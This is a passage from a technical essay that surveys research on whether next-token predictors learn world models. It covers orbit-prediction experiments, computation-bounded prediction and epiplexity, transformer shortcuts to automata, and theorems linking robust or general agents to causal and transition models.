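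2. Find the period T and the time t since the planet was closest to the star.
3. Solve Kepler's equation, 2πt/T = E − e sin E, for the angle E.
4. Calculate the position from x = a(cos E − e) and y = a√(1 − e²) sin E, with the star at the origin and the closest point on the positive x axis.

Newton's method starts from the current position and velocity, calculates the acceleration toward the star, updates the velocity and position for a very short time step, and repeats. Suppose a = 1 and e = 0.5. A quarter of a period after the closest approach, Kepler's equation gives E = 2.021, which puts the planet at (−0.935, 0.780). Newton's method gives the same point, up to rounding errors, without using an ellipse.

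Two predictors that always give the same positions have the same loss, so the loss can't distinguish between them. Vafa and colleagues describe their data as simulations of Newton's laws, but they explain in the appendix that they produced the trajectories by solving Kepler's equation. A network that fitted ellipses would therefore have learned the procedure that generated its training data.

The two methods differ on other problems. If the planets attracted one another, their orbits would no longer be exact ellipses, and Newton's law would predict them better. Newton's law also applies to tides and falling objects, which can't be predicted from an ellipse. But the training data contained none of these cases.

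Something else must therefore lead a learner to either description. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical neural network that Kepler's contemporaries might have built, one version of which includes Kepler's assumption that planets follow simple geometric paths. For Newton's description, Vafa and colleagues cite Lemos and colleagues, who recovered the law of gravitation from a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design.

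### Ellipses with a long memory, forces with a short one

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for weaker assumptions that would be enough. They first examined how Vafa and colleagues had turned positions into tokens. A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers called an *embedding*, which starts out random. Neighboring position bins therefore have embeddings as unrelated as those of distant bins until training brings the neighbors' embeddings closer together.

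In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe recovered the bins' coordinates from their embeddings with an R² of only about 0.86. In the recovered coordinates, a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. In smaller experiments with one-dimensional waves, Liu and colleagues found that using more bins made the map worse unless the amount of data also grew. By their fitted formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

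They call the poor map a "deal breaker" because the force depends on distance. This is too strong, since the embeddings are only the network's input. The network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, so its later layers must have located the planets much more precisely than a linear reading of the embeddings suggests.

Liu and colleagues then represented coordinates as continuous numbers instead of bins. Small errors now accumulated when the network predicted many steps ahead, and predicted planets sometimes fell into the star. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training largely fixed this. With the best amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every amount of training data they tried.

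This still did not produce Newton's description. Linear probes found the parameters of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less well. The result reversed when Liu and colleagues let the network see only the last two positions, which is enough to determine the next one under Newton's law:

| Positions the network can see | R² for ellipse parameters | R² for force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
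| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

The short context makes the force easy to find because a linear probe could calculate its horizontal and vertical components from an accurate predictor's two inputs and output. Without gravity, the planet would continue in a straight line, and its next position would be twice the current position minus the previous one. Over a short time step, gravity shifts the planet from that position by roughly its acceleration times the square of the step, and an accurate predictor must include this shift in its output. The probes also recovered the strength of the force, which is better evidence because it is not a linear function of the components.

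The experiment also doesn't test whether the network learned how the force depends on the two masses. Every orbit had the same star mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. The network may still have learned how acceleration changes with distance from a star of that mass.

The network with the long context predicted the orbits more accurately. Liu and colleagues say this is because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. A Newtonian predictor could gain much of the same advantage by using earlier positions to estimate the planet's current position and velocity. In their experiment, though, the network whose activations recorded the force most accurately was the worse predictor, so anyone choosing the network with the lower error would have picked the one that fitted ellipses.

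## Predictors with limited computation

Kepler's and Newton's methods both take little computing time, so a network could use either one to predict an orbit. For other text, calculating the true next-token probabilities could take longer than any computer can run. The definition of an optimal predictor sets no limit on computing time, and neither do the arguments built on it. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count a program's running time, Solomonoff's mixture runs every program, and the theorem about causal states holds however long it takes to compute the causal state from a prefix.

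When computation is limited, the best predictor that can run may have a much higher loss than the optimal predictor. It may also work quite differently from the process that generated the text.

### Text that is harder to predict than to write

A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. Computing the hash is quick, but for a good hash function, no known method recovers the original text (the plaintext) much faster than trying candidates one by one. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, imagines text that gives a hash followed by its plaintext. The writer chooses the plaintext, computes the hash and prints the hash first, but a predictor that reads from left to right has to reverse the hash to predict the plaintext.

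Suppose the plaintext is 20 random lowercase letters and the hash is 256 bits long. The letters have an entropy of 94 bits, and the hash adds nothing because the letters determine it. By the chain rule, the optimal predictor loses 94 bits in either order. A fast predictor that can compute hashes but not reverse them matches this only if the plaintext comes first:

| Order of the text | Loss of the optimal predictor (bits) | Loss of the fast predictor (bits) |
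|---|---|---|
| Plaintext, then hash | 94 | 94 |
| Hash, then plaintext | 94 | about 350 |

When the hash comes first, the optimal predictor incurs its 94 bits of loss on the hash, because only about 2 × 10²⁸ of the 10⁷⁷ possible hashes occur. It then predicts the plaintext with near certainty. The fast predictor treats the hash as 256 coin flips and the plaintext as 20 unrelated letters.

The fast predictor may contain the complete mechanism behind this text, which is to pick 20 letters and compute their hash. But the mechanism helps only near the end. Once 16 letters are visible, the predictor can compute the hash for all 456,976 combinations of the last four and see which one matches. This saves about 19 of the 350 bits.

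Yudkowsky was replying to people who thought that a system trained to imitate human text could not become more capable than the people who wrote it. He also mentioned the results sections of scientific papers, where the writer only has to report what happened but a predictor has to work it out in advance. If the earlier sections and known science determine the result, the optimal predictor gets it right even if no scientist could have predicted it.

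One commenter on *GPTs are predictors not imitators* objects that there is no reason to think existing network designs can ever get that good at prediction. Another replies that Yudkowsky claims only that training keeps rewarding better prediction beyond the human level. Both points can be true, because the hash example shows that the training objective doesn't stop at human ability but isn't evidence about how far a network will get.

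Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove a similar result for text of the form "The prime factors of m are p₁ × p₂". A program can write such text quickly by choosing two large primes and multiplying them. They assume, as cryptographers commonly do, that no efficient algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the text's length) can factor more than 1 percent of such products once the primes are long enough. Under this assumption, for long enough numbers, the distribution of any efficient next-token predictor has a total variation distance of at least 0.99 from the true one.

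### What counts as noise

If no feasible predictor reaches the optimum, one can ask instead what the best feasible predictor contains. Finzi and colleagues answer with a version of the two-part code that limits running time. Consider all programs that can calculate the probability of a data set X, and generate samples like it, within T steps. Let P\* be the one that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))]

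where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over data sets from the source. The length of P\* is the *epiplexity* of the source, and its expected log loss is the *time-bounded entropy*. Epiplexity measures how much structure is worth describing for a predictor with that much time, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to it.

The time limit matters greatly for the output of a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. Cryptographers believe such generators exist, but nobody has proved it. Suppose the seed has 256 bits and the output has a million. A predictor with unlimited time can try every seed, so the entropy is only 256 bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an efficient predictor, the time-bounded entropy is almost the full length of the output and the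 epiplexity is almost constant.

To see why, suppose an efficient program assigned the generator's typical outputs at least 2²⁰ times the probability they would have under coin flips. At most one in 2²⁰ of all million-bit strings can have that much probability, because otherwise the total would exceed 1. An efficient test could then check whether a string is among them. The generator's outputs would usually pass and coin flips almost never would, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom generator.

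The best efficient model of this source therefore treats every bit as a coin flip and leaves out the generator. Although the generator is short and quick to run, adding it to a model that lacks the seed makes the program longer and doesn't noticeably lower the loss. The same would be true if quantum noise came from such a generator, as in Schmidhuber's imagined universe. Efficient predictors would then have about the same loss as if the noise were truly random.

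The order of the data also matters. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on Lichess chess games, with the final position written either after the moves or before them. Given enough computation, putting the position first gave higher time-bounded entropy but also higher estimated epiplexity. After fine-tuning, the networks trained on that order solved chess puzzles about as well as the others and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

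The researchers attribute this to a richer representation of the board, which the network needs to work out the moves from the final position. If so, the network learned more about the game from the text that was harder to predict. But the judging task also begins with a written position, so practice at reading positions may explain part of the advantage.

### Structure that the generating program lacks

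A predictor may also need structure that the generating program doesn't have. In another experiment by Finzi and colleagues, a program starts with a random row of 32 black and white cells and applies a cellular automaton called rule 30 four times. Under this rule, a cell becomes black if exactly one of two conditions holds: its left neighbor is black, or the cell itself, its right neighbor, or both are black. The network sees the starting row with h cells hidden and has to predict the final row.

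With three hidden cells, eight starting rows are possible. An exact predictor can run the rule on all eight and, as each cell of the final row appears, discard the starting rows that give a different value. The generating program runs the rule on only one row. The network's loss converged to h bits, the minimum, but the computation needed for training grew exponentially with h. This fits a strategy of trying all 2ʰ candidates, although the researchers inferred the strategy from the amount of computation and did not look for it inside the network.

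They also used random sequences of eight symbols in which the probabilities of the next symbol depend on the current one. Each sequence came with a table of these probabilities, with some entries hidden. The network first learned to read the visible entries and later learned to estimate the hidden ones from the sequence so far. Its final loss matched the theoretical value for doing both, though the program that generates the sequences never estimates anything. Even a predictor with unlimited time would have to make this kind of inference, so the example mainly illustrates that predicting a sequence can require inference that generating it does not.

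Experiments on three cellular automata give the clearest case of limited computation leading to a different kind of model. For each rule, networks were trained on 100 million tokens to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, given the complete starting row.

| Rule | Behavior | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | regular and easy to reverse | low | low |
| 30 | looks random | high | low |
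| 54 | moving patterns that collide | medium | high |

Eight bits specify any of these rules, and applying one takes only 3,072 cell updates. The starting row determines the result, so an optimal predictor would have zero loss on all three. But the transformer had a fixed number of layers and had to produce the final row without writing down the steps in between, and it made no progress on rule 30.

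Rule 54 produces *gliders*, small patterns that keep their shape as they move along the row. A predictor that can't calculate every step can predict fairly well by recognizing the gliders and learning what happens when they collide. Its program runs faster than one that applies the rule 48 times, but it is longer because gliders aren't part of the rule's definition.

Finzi and colleagues compared a network that predicts the final row directly with one that writes out intermediate rows. With little computation, the direct network did better. Beyond a certain amount, the step-by-step network suddenly overtook it and the estimated epiplexity fell, probably because the step-by-step network had learned the short rule. The researchers did not identify individual gliders in the direct network, but the drop is good evidence that extra computation can replace a complicated model with a simpler one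 that is closer to the real mechanism.

They expect human text to behave differently at any realistic scale. A program that simulated physics might be simple, but it would need too much computation for anyone to run. If text is deep in Bennett's sense, meaning that the shortest programs that produce it are slow, a fast program has to be longer. The best feasible predictor of human text may therefore contain people, objects and habits as basic parts, as a glider model contains gliders, without deriving them from physics.

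Finzi and colleagues can prove much less than these examples suggest. They show that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), some sources have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. They think there is probably no fixed limit on how much larger the best bounded model can be than the program that generated the data, but they don't prove it. Epiplexity also measures only the amount of structure, so a high value could come from facts about the world or from elaborate rules of punctuation.

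### Shortcuts to automata

A transformer's fixed number of layers also affects how it can track the state of an automaton. A DFA reads one token at a time, so a walk of 100 tokens takes 100 updates. In the corridor with five cells, a network can find the current cell faster by computing 1 plus the number of "right" tokens minus the number of "left" tokens. It can count both kinds of token in parallel without working out the earlier positions.

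This shortcut is exact on valid walks but doesn't account for the walls. After "left right", the DFA is in its reject state because the first step went through the wall, but the count still gives the walker's position as cell 1, where it started.

A more general shortcut works for any DFA. Each token defines a small table that lists the next state for every current state. A predictor can combine the tables of neighboring tokens in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. For 100 tokens, this takes seven rounds instead of 100 updates. Unlike counting, this method contains the transition rule but applies it in a different order.

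*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) showed that shortcuts with far fewer layers than tokens are very common, and that for some automata the number of layers doesn't have to grow with the length of the sequence. In experiments, transformers trained in the ordinary way learned such shortcuts. Most of the network studies described above came later, and several of their results fit these findings, including the belief corrections that Piotrowski and colleagues found and the special-case rules that Lin and colleagues found in OthelloGPT.

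In the rule 54 experiment, a network didn't have to rely on shortcuts if it could write out intermediate states. Language models that reason in writing before they answer can also write out intermediate states. The number of steps a network is allowed to take can therefore affect whether it uses the real transitions, even if the data and the loss are the same.

### Text that passes every small test

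One can also limit the tests that a predictor has to pass. Cao and Vempala define a *distinguisher* as a function that takes a prefix from a real document and the k tokens after it, and outputs 0 or 1. For example, it might output 1 if those tokens contain a wrong sum. Its *advantage* is the rate at which it outputs 1 for the model's continuations minus the rate for the real ones. If it outputs 1 for 3 percent of the model's continuations and 1 percent of the real ones, its advantage is 0.02.

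If a predictor's avoidable loss is δ nats per token, a distinguisher of any size that sees k tokens has an advantage of at most √(kδ/2). With δ = 0.01 and k = 10, the bound is 0.22. This bound is of little use for a fast predictor of hashes, which is far from the true distribution.

The main theorem doesn't require the loss to be near the source's entropy. It concerns recurrent networks, and the distinguishers are also recurrent networks, with at most ℓ nodes and a limited running time τ. Minimizing next-token loss over networks of a suitable size gives a model against which no such distinguisher has an advantage above ε. Up to a constant factor, the model needs at most

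(k²/ε⁴) × (ℓ + k)

nodes, however long the documents are. The proof works as follows:

1. Suppose a distinguisher has advantage α against a model. Divide the text into blocks of k tokens, multiply the probability of each block for which the distinguisher outputs 1 by e^(−α), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. With a suitable starting point for the blocks, this lowers the average loss by at least α²/(4k) nats per token.
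2. A slightly larger recurrent network can compute the new probabilities.
3. If the best network of the next larger size improves the loss by less than ε²/(4k), then no distinguisher within the limits has an advantage above ε against the current model.
4. Loss can't fall below zero, so only a limited number of sizes can be followed by a larger improvement.

With k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the threshold in step 3 is 0.00025 nats. If the vocabulary has two tokens, a model that gives both equal probability starts with a loss of 0.693 nats, so at most 2,772 sizes can fail. Cao and Vempala choose a size at random from a range ten times as long, so the first comparison has at least a 90 percent chance of success, and nobody has to know or construct a distinguisher.

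For distinguishers of 1,000 nodes, the formula gives about a billion nodes, before the constant factor. The running time is far worse, because the construction in the proof goes through every possible continuation of k tokens. The bound on it is

τ × (k × 2ᵏ)^(O(k/ε²))

where O hides a constant. Even if that constant were 1, the running time in this example could be 10⁴⁰¹⁰ times τ. The theorem thus keeps the network fairly small but lets it compute for an astronomically long time. Some of this is probably unavoidable. A small distinguisher can multiply two proposed prime factors and check the result, so a model that passes the test must print correct factors. The theorem also assumes that training finds the network with the lowest loss, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

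In Connect-4, a distinguisher can detect illegal moves by counting the pieces in each of the seven columns, so a model that passes these tests must continue real games legally nearly every time. It has a world model in the sense that it produces correct continuations, but this holds only on average and only over k moves. With ε = 0.01, one continuation in 100 could still be illegal, and all the illegal ones could follow the same rare kind of position.

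A predictor can pass these tests without modeling the source's mechanism. No distinguisher of any size can do better than chance at telling apart the logs of the two factories, one with worn parts and the other with a lottery.

Two distributions can assign very different probabilities to the same strings and still be indistinguishable to tests with limited computation. A million coin flips can produce any of 2^1,000,000 strings, while a pseudorandom generator with a 256-bit seed can produce at most 2^256 of them. The total variation distance between these two distributions is almost 1, yet no efficient test can distinguish their outputs.

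## Added conditions under which a world model does follow

A predictor can pass every efficient test without this showing which mechanism produced the text. Some theorems do show that a world model follows, but each requires something beyond good prediction: good decisions after the environment changes, success at many goals, or training that also covers the network's own activations.

### The good regulator theorem

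In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that controls a system, such as a thermostat. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that the paper's theorem proves much less than its title suggests, only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, so it always responds to the same state in the same way.

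That function can be trivial. Suppose a tank's level stays constant as long as a valve is shut. A regulator that always keeps the valve shut is optimal, but it does the same thing in every state, so its behavior contains no information about the tank. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism and concludes that a deterministic policy is not meaningful evidence of a model.

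### Good decisions after a change

The logs of the two factories, one with worn parts and one with a lottery, have the same probabilities until a mechanic intervenes. Richens and Everitt add a premise about such interventions. They ask what an agent must know to keep making good decisions after its environment changes.

The world model here is a causal model, which consists of a graph with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects and the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes. It also gives the probabilities that result when someone forces a variable to take a certain value.

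The agent makes one decision, which doesn't affect the environment, and receives a score. Its regret is the gap between its expected score and the best possible one. A *shift* changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, and the agent knows which shift has occurred. A shift can also be a random mixture of such changes.

Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent decides optimally after every distribution shift, its decisions determine the causal model of everything that influences the score, apart from finely tuned exceptions. If its regret is small but not zero, the errors in the recovered probabilities are roughly proportional to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

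The proof works by finding the shifts at which the agent changes its decision. For example, suppose half the patients in a hospital sleep badly, and 40 percent of those have a headache in the morning. Nobody who sleeps well has one, so the overall rate is 20 percent. Either poor sleep causes the headaches or the headaches cause poor sleep, and the records fit both. An agent bets on whether a patient has a headache and scores a point if it is right.

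1. Give a random fraction q of patients a drug that always causes a headache. The probability of a headache is now q + 0.2(1 − q). An optimal agent starts betting on a headache when this passes one half, at q = 0.375. Anyone who observes that switch can calculate the original 20 percent.
2. Repeat this after a loud noise has kept all the patients awake. If poor sleep causes headaches, the starting rate is now 40 percent and the agent switches at q = 0.167. If headaches cause poor sleep, the noise makes no difference and the agent still switches at 0.375.

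We can thus infer the direction of causation from the bets, but not from the records. But the premise is already close to the conclusion, since an agent that bets correctly after every intervention has in effect answered questions about causes. More surprisingly, one decision can reveal the relations among all the variables that affect the score, including some the agent never observes.

The theorem also concerns behavior, so a lookup table with the right decision for every shift would satisfy it. Richens and Everitt therefore call the agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, which leaves open how the agent stores or uses the information.

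Richens and Everitt's theorem covers prediction tasks, so it would apply to a text predictor that stayed nearly optimal after every shift in the world behind the text. Ordinary training doesn't require this. They add that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine. The factory logs are an example of such data.

### Success at many goals

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goals instead. The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other. The agent sees the current state in full, and each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences.

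They prove that anyone who can observe which actions the agent chooses for different goals can recover the transition probabilities. A door with two states, open and shut, shows how. Pushing the shut door opens it with probability 0.3, and an open door closes again if the agent waits. To recover the 0.3, give the agent this goal for different values of k:

- *Either* push now, and then make ten further pushes on the shut door, of which at most k open it.
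- *Or* wait now, and then make ten further pushes on the shut door, of which more than k open it.

The first action commits the agent to one option and doesn't count as one of the ten pushes. An optimal agent chooses the likelier option:

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | wait |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | wait |
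| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | push |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | push |

With 10 pushes, the first action changes at k = 3. The procedure subtracts one half from k and divides by the number of pushes, which gives an estimate of 0.25. With 100 pushes, the first action changes at k = 30 and the estimate is 0.295. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition rule.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Let δ be its failure rate, which means that it achieves every goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. With δ = 0.5 and ten pushes, the change could come at k = 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate would lie between 0.15 and 0.35. If the agent meets this standard for all goals with up to n sub-goals, the error in the estimate P̂ of a transition probability P satisfies

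|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

A goal with 100 pushes has 201 sub-goals. For P = 0.3, the bound is then 0.046 for a perfect agent and 0.065 for one with δ = 0.5. For any δ below 1, the bound shrinks toward zero as n grows.

Rare transitions can still go undetected. If a push opened the door only once in 1,000 tries, an optimal agent with 100 pushes would always bet on few openings, just as it would if the door never opened.

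A companion theorem covers agents that are optimal only for goals they must reach in one step. Their choices put no limits on any transition probability and show, at most, that one action is at least as likely to work as another. For example, if pushing and waiting are equally likely to open a door, an agent that always pushes is optimal whether that probability is 1 percent or 99 percent.

Next-token prediction can still yield transition probabilities, even though it predicts only one step ahead, because a predictor outputs probabilities, whereas the one-step agent reveals only a choice. If a text recorded every state and action of the door, an optimal next-token predictor would give the 0.3 directly.

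The theorem applies only when the agent observes the full state of its environment, which ordinary text rarely records. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables to be equally flexible. They also say their proof shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

The researchers tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's premise. But the researchers had built the agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from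 an agent's choices, but it doesn't show that agents built without a model acquire one.

An agent also needs less causal knowledge to succeed at many goals than to make good decisions after every shift. If two variables change in the same step, the transition probabilities usually don't determine which one affects the other, and the agent can plan perfectly without knowing.

### Predicting the next activation

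Another approach adds a premise about training. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* uses "belief state" for any summary of the prefix that keeps all the prefix's information about future tokens. It cites a 2025 theorem by Hu and colleagues that optimal next-token prediction doesn't require a transformer's final-layer activations to be a belief state, because the transformer can look up earlier tokens again.

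The paper proves that the activations must be a world model if they give exactly the correct next-token probabilities and if the current activations and the new token exactly determine the next activations. Shalizi and Shalizi's test for a sufficient statistic has the same two conditions.

In the Zero-One-Random process, a plain transformer can have the same final activations after 01 and 10. The second condition rules this out because, under it, adding a 0 to both sequences would again produce identical activations, but the correct next token is 0 after 010 and 1 after 100.

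To move the transformer toward the second condition, the researchers train a small second network to predict the transformer's next final-layer activations and add its error to the loss. The theorem doesn't guarantee a compact summary, because activations that stored the whole prefix would also satisfy both conditions.

The table compares this method with ordinary training and with training to predict several tokens ahead. In Countdown, a network must use arithmetic on a given set of numbers to reach a target.

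| | Next token only | Several tokens ahead | Next activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, compression score | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Manhattan, valid routes with 75% detours | 85% | 95% | 95% |
| Manhattan, effective dimensions of the activations | 160.1 | 57.7 | 52.7 |
| Countdown, puzzles solved | 33.1% | 57.3% | 58.7% |

The middle method also achieves most of the improvement over ordinary training, so that improvement may come from looking further ahead rather than from predicting activations. The evidence for predicting activations is stronger when both methods use the shortest prediction horizon, where it scores 54.8 percent on Countdown and the middle method scores 39.2 percent.

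The benefit was small on ordinary text. The researchers trained networks with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web pages. The best version of the method raised the average benchmark score from 58.82 to 59.21, but its next-token loss was about 0.05 bits per token higher.

*One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (Wang, Cai and Hong, 2026) objects to related methods for images and time series. It defines a world model as a probability distribution over the next state that one can sample from repeatedly. A network trained to minimize squared error learns only the average next state.

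In one example, each number is 0.9 times the previous one plus random noise. The fitted rule has a squared error of 0.998 one step ahead and 5.10 sixteen steps ahead. The true coefficient gives the same errors, so the growth is not due to a fault in training. The rule does not give the spread of possible futures, but here one can estimate that spread from the one-step errors.

The objection is stronger for curved relationships. Suppose the next number is the square of the current one plus noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Starting from 0, the average next number is 0. Squaring that average predicts 0 for the number after that, but the true average is 1, because squaring makes negative noise positive, so it no longer cancels the positive noise.

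Another example is a point moving around a circle when the network sees only its horizontal position. The same position can occur on the upper or lower half, where the point moves in opposite directions. Sixteen steps ahead, a predictor that used only the current position had an error of 0.778, while one that used the last eight positions had an error of 0.056. Both were trained on one-step predictions, so the difference came from information about the point's state, not from training on a longer horizon.

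For text, the problem with averages does not arise if the current activations contain everything that affects the next ones. The only uncertainty is then which token comes next, and the transformer gives a full probability distribution for that. Once the token is known, a deterministic transformer has only one possible set of next activations. If the current activations omit something relevant, the second network can learn only an average, and Wang and colleagues' objection applies.

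### States that depend on the available tests

The Myhill–Nerode theorem separates two prefixes if some continuation, of any length, is valid after only one of them. *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (Nixon, 2026) limits the tests to what a particular kind of agent can do. The agent has limited memory and acts for a fixed number of steps in an environment whose state it can't see. Two histories of observations count as the same state if every agent of that kind would have the same probabilities of future observations after both.

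For any fixed set of agents, Nixon proves that these states form a model that gives every agent in the set the correct observation probabilities. No model built by grouping histories can do this with fewer states, and the smallest one is unique apart from the names of its states. Removing agents from the set can cause states to merge but not to split.

He illustrates this with Tiger, a standard puzzle in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. At each step, an agent can open a door or listen, but it sometimes hears the tiger on the wrong side. Over ten steps, there are 2,047 possible histories of observations. These reduce to 56 states for agents that repeat one action throughout, and to 1,024 for agents that can follow a fixed schedule of different actions.

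An agent that only listens needs to know how often it heard the tiger on each side, which gives t + 1 possible states after t observations. These add up to 55 for t = 0 to 9, and all complete histories share one more state because nothing remains to predict, for a total of 56. In the usual version of the puzzle, opening a door starts a new round, so earlier sounds no longer matter. The order of the sounds therefore also matters for agents that may open a door partway through. This gives 2ᵗ possible states after t observations, which add up to 1,023, or 1,024 with the final state.

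Although the environment is the same in both cases, a 56-state model is complete for one set of agents and too coarse for the other. Anyone who claims that a predictor has recovered the world's states in this sense therefore has to specify the tests.

The guarantee covers any score that depends only on the agent's observations and actions. The usual score in Tiger depends on where the tiger is, so the exact guarantee doesn't apply. In Nixon's experiments, however, the policies chosen with the 1,024-state model scored as well on the original puzzle as the best policies of the same kind.
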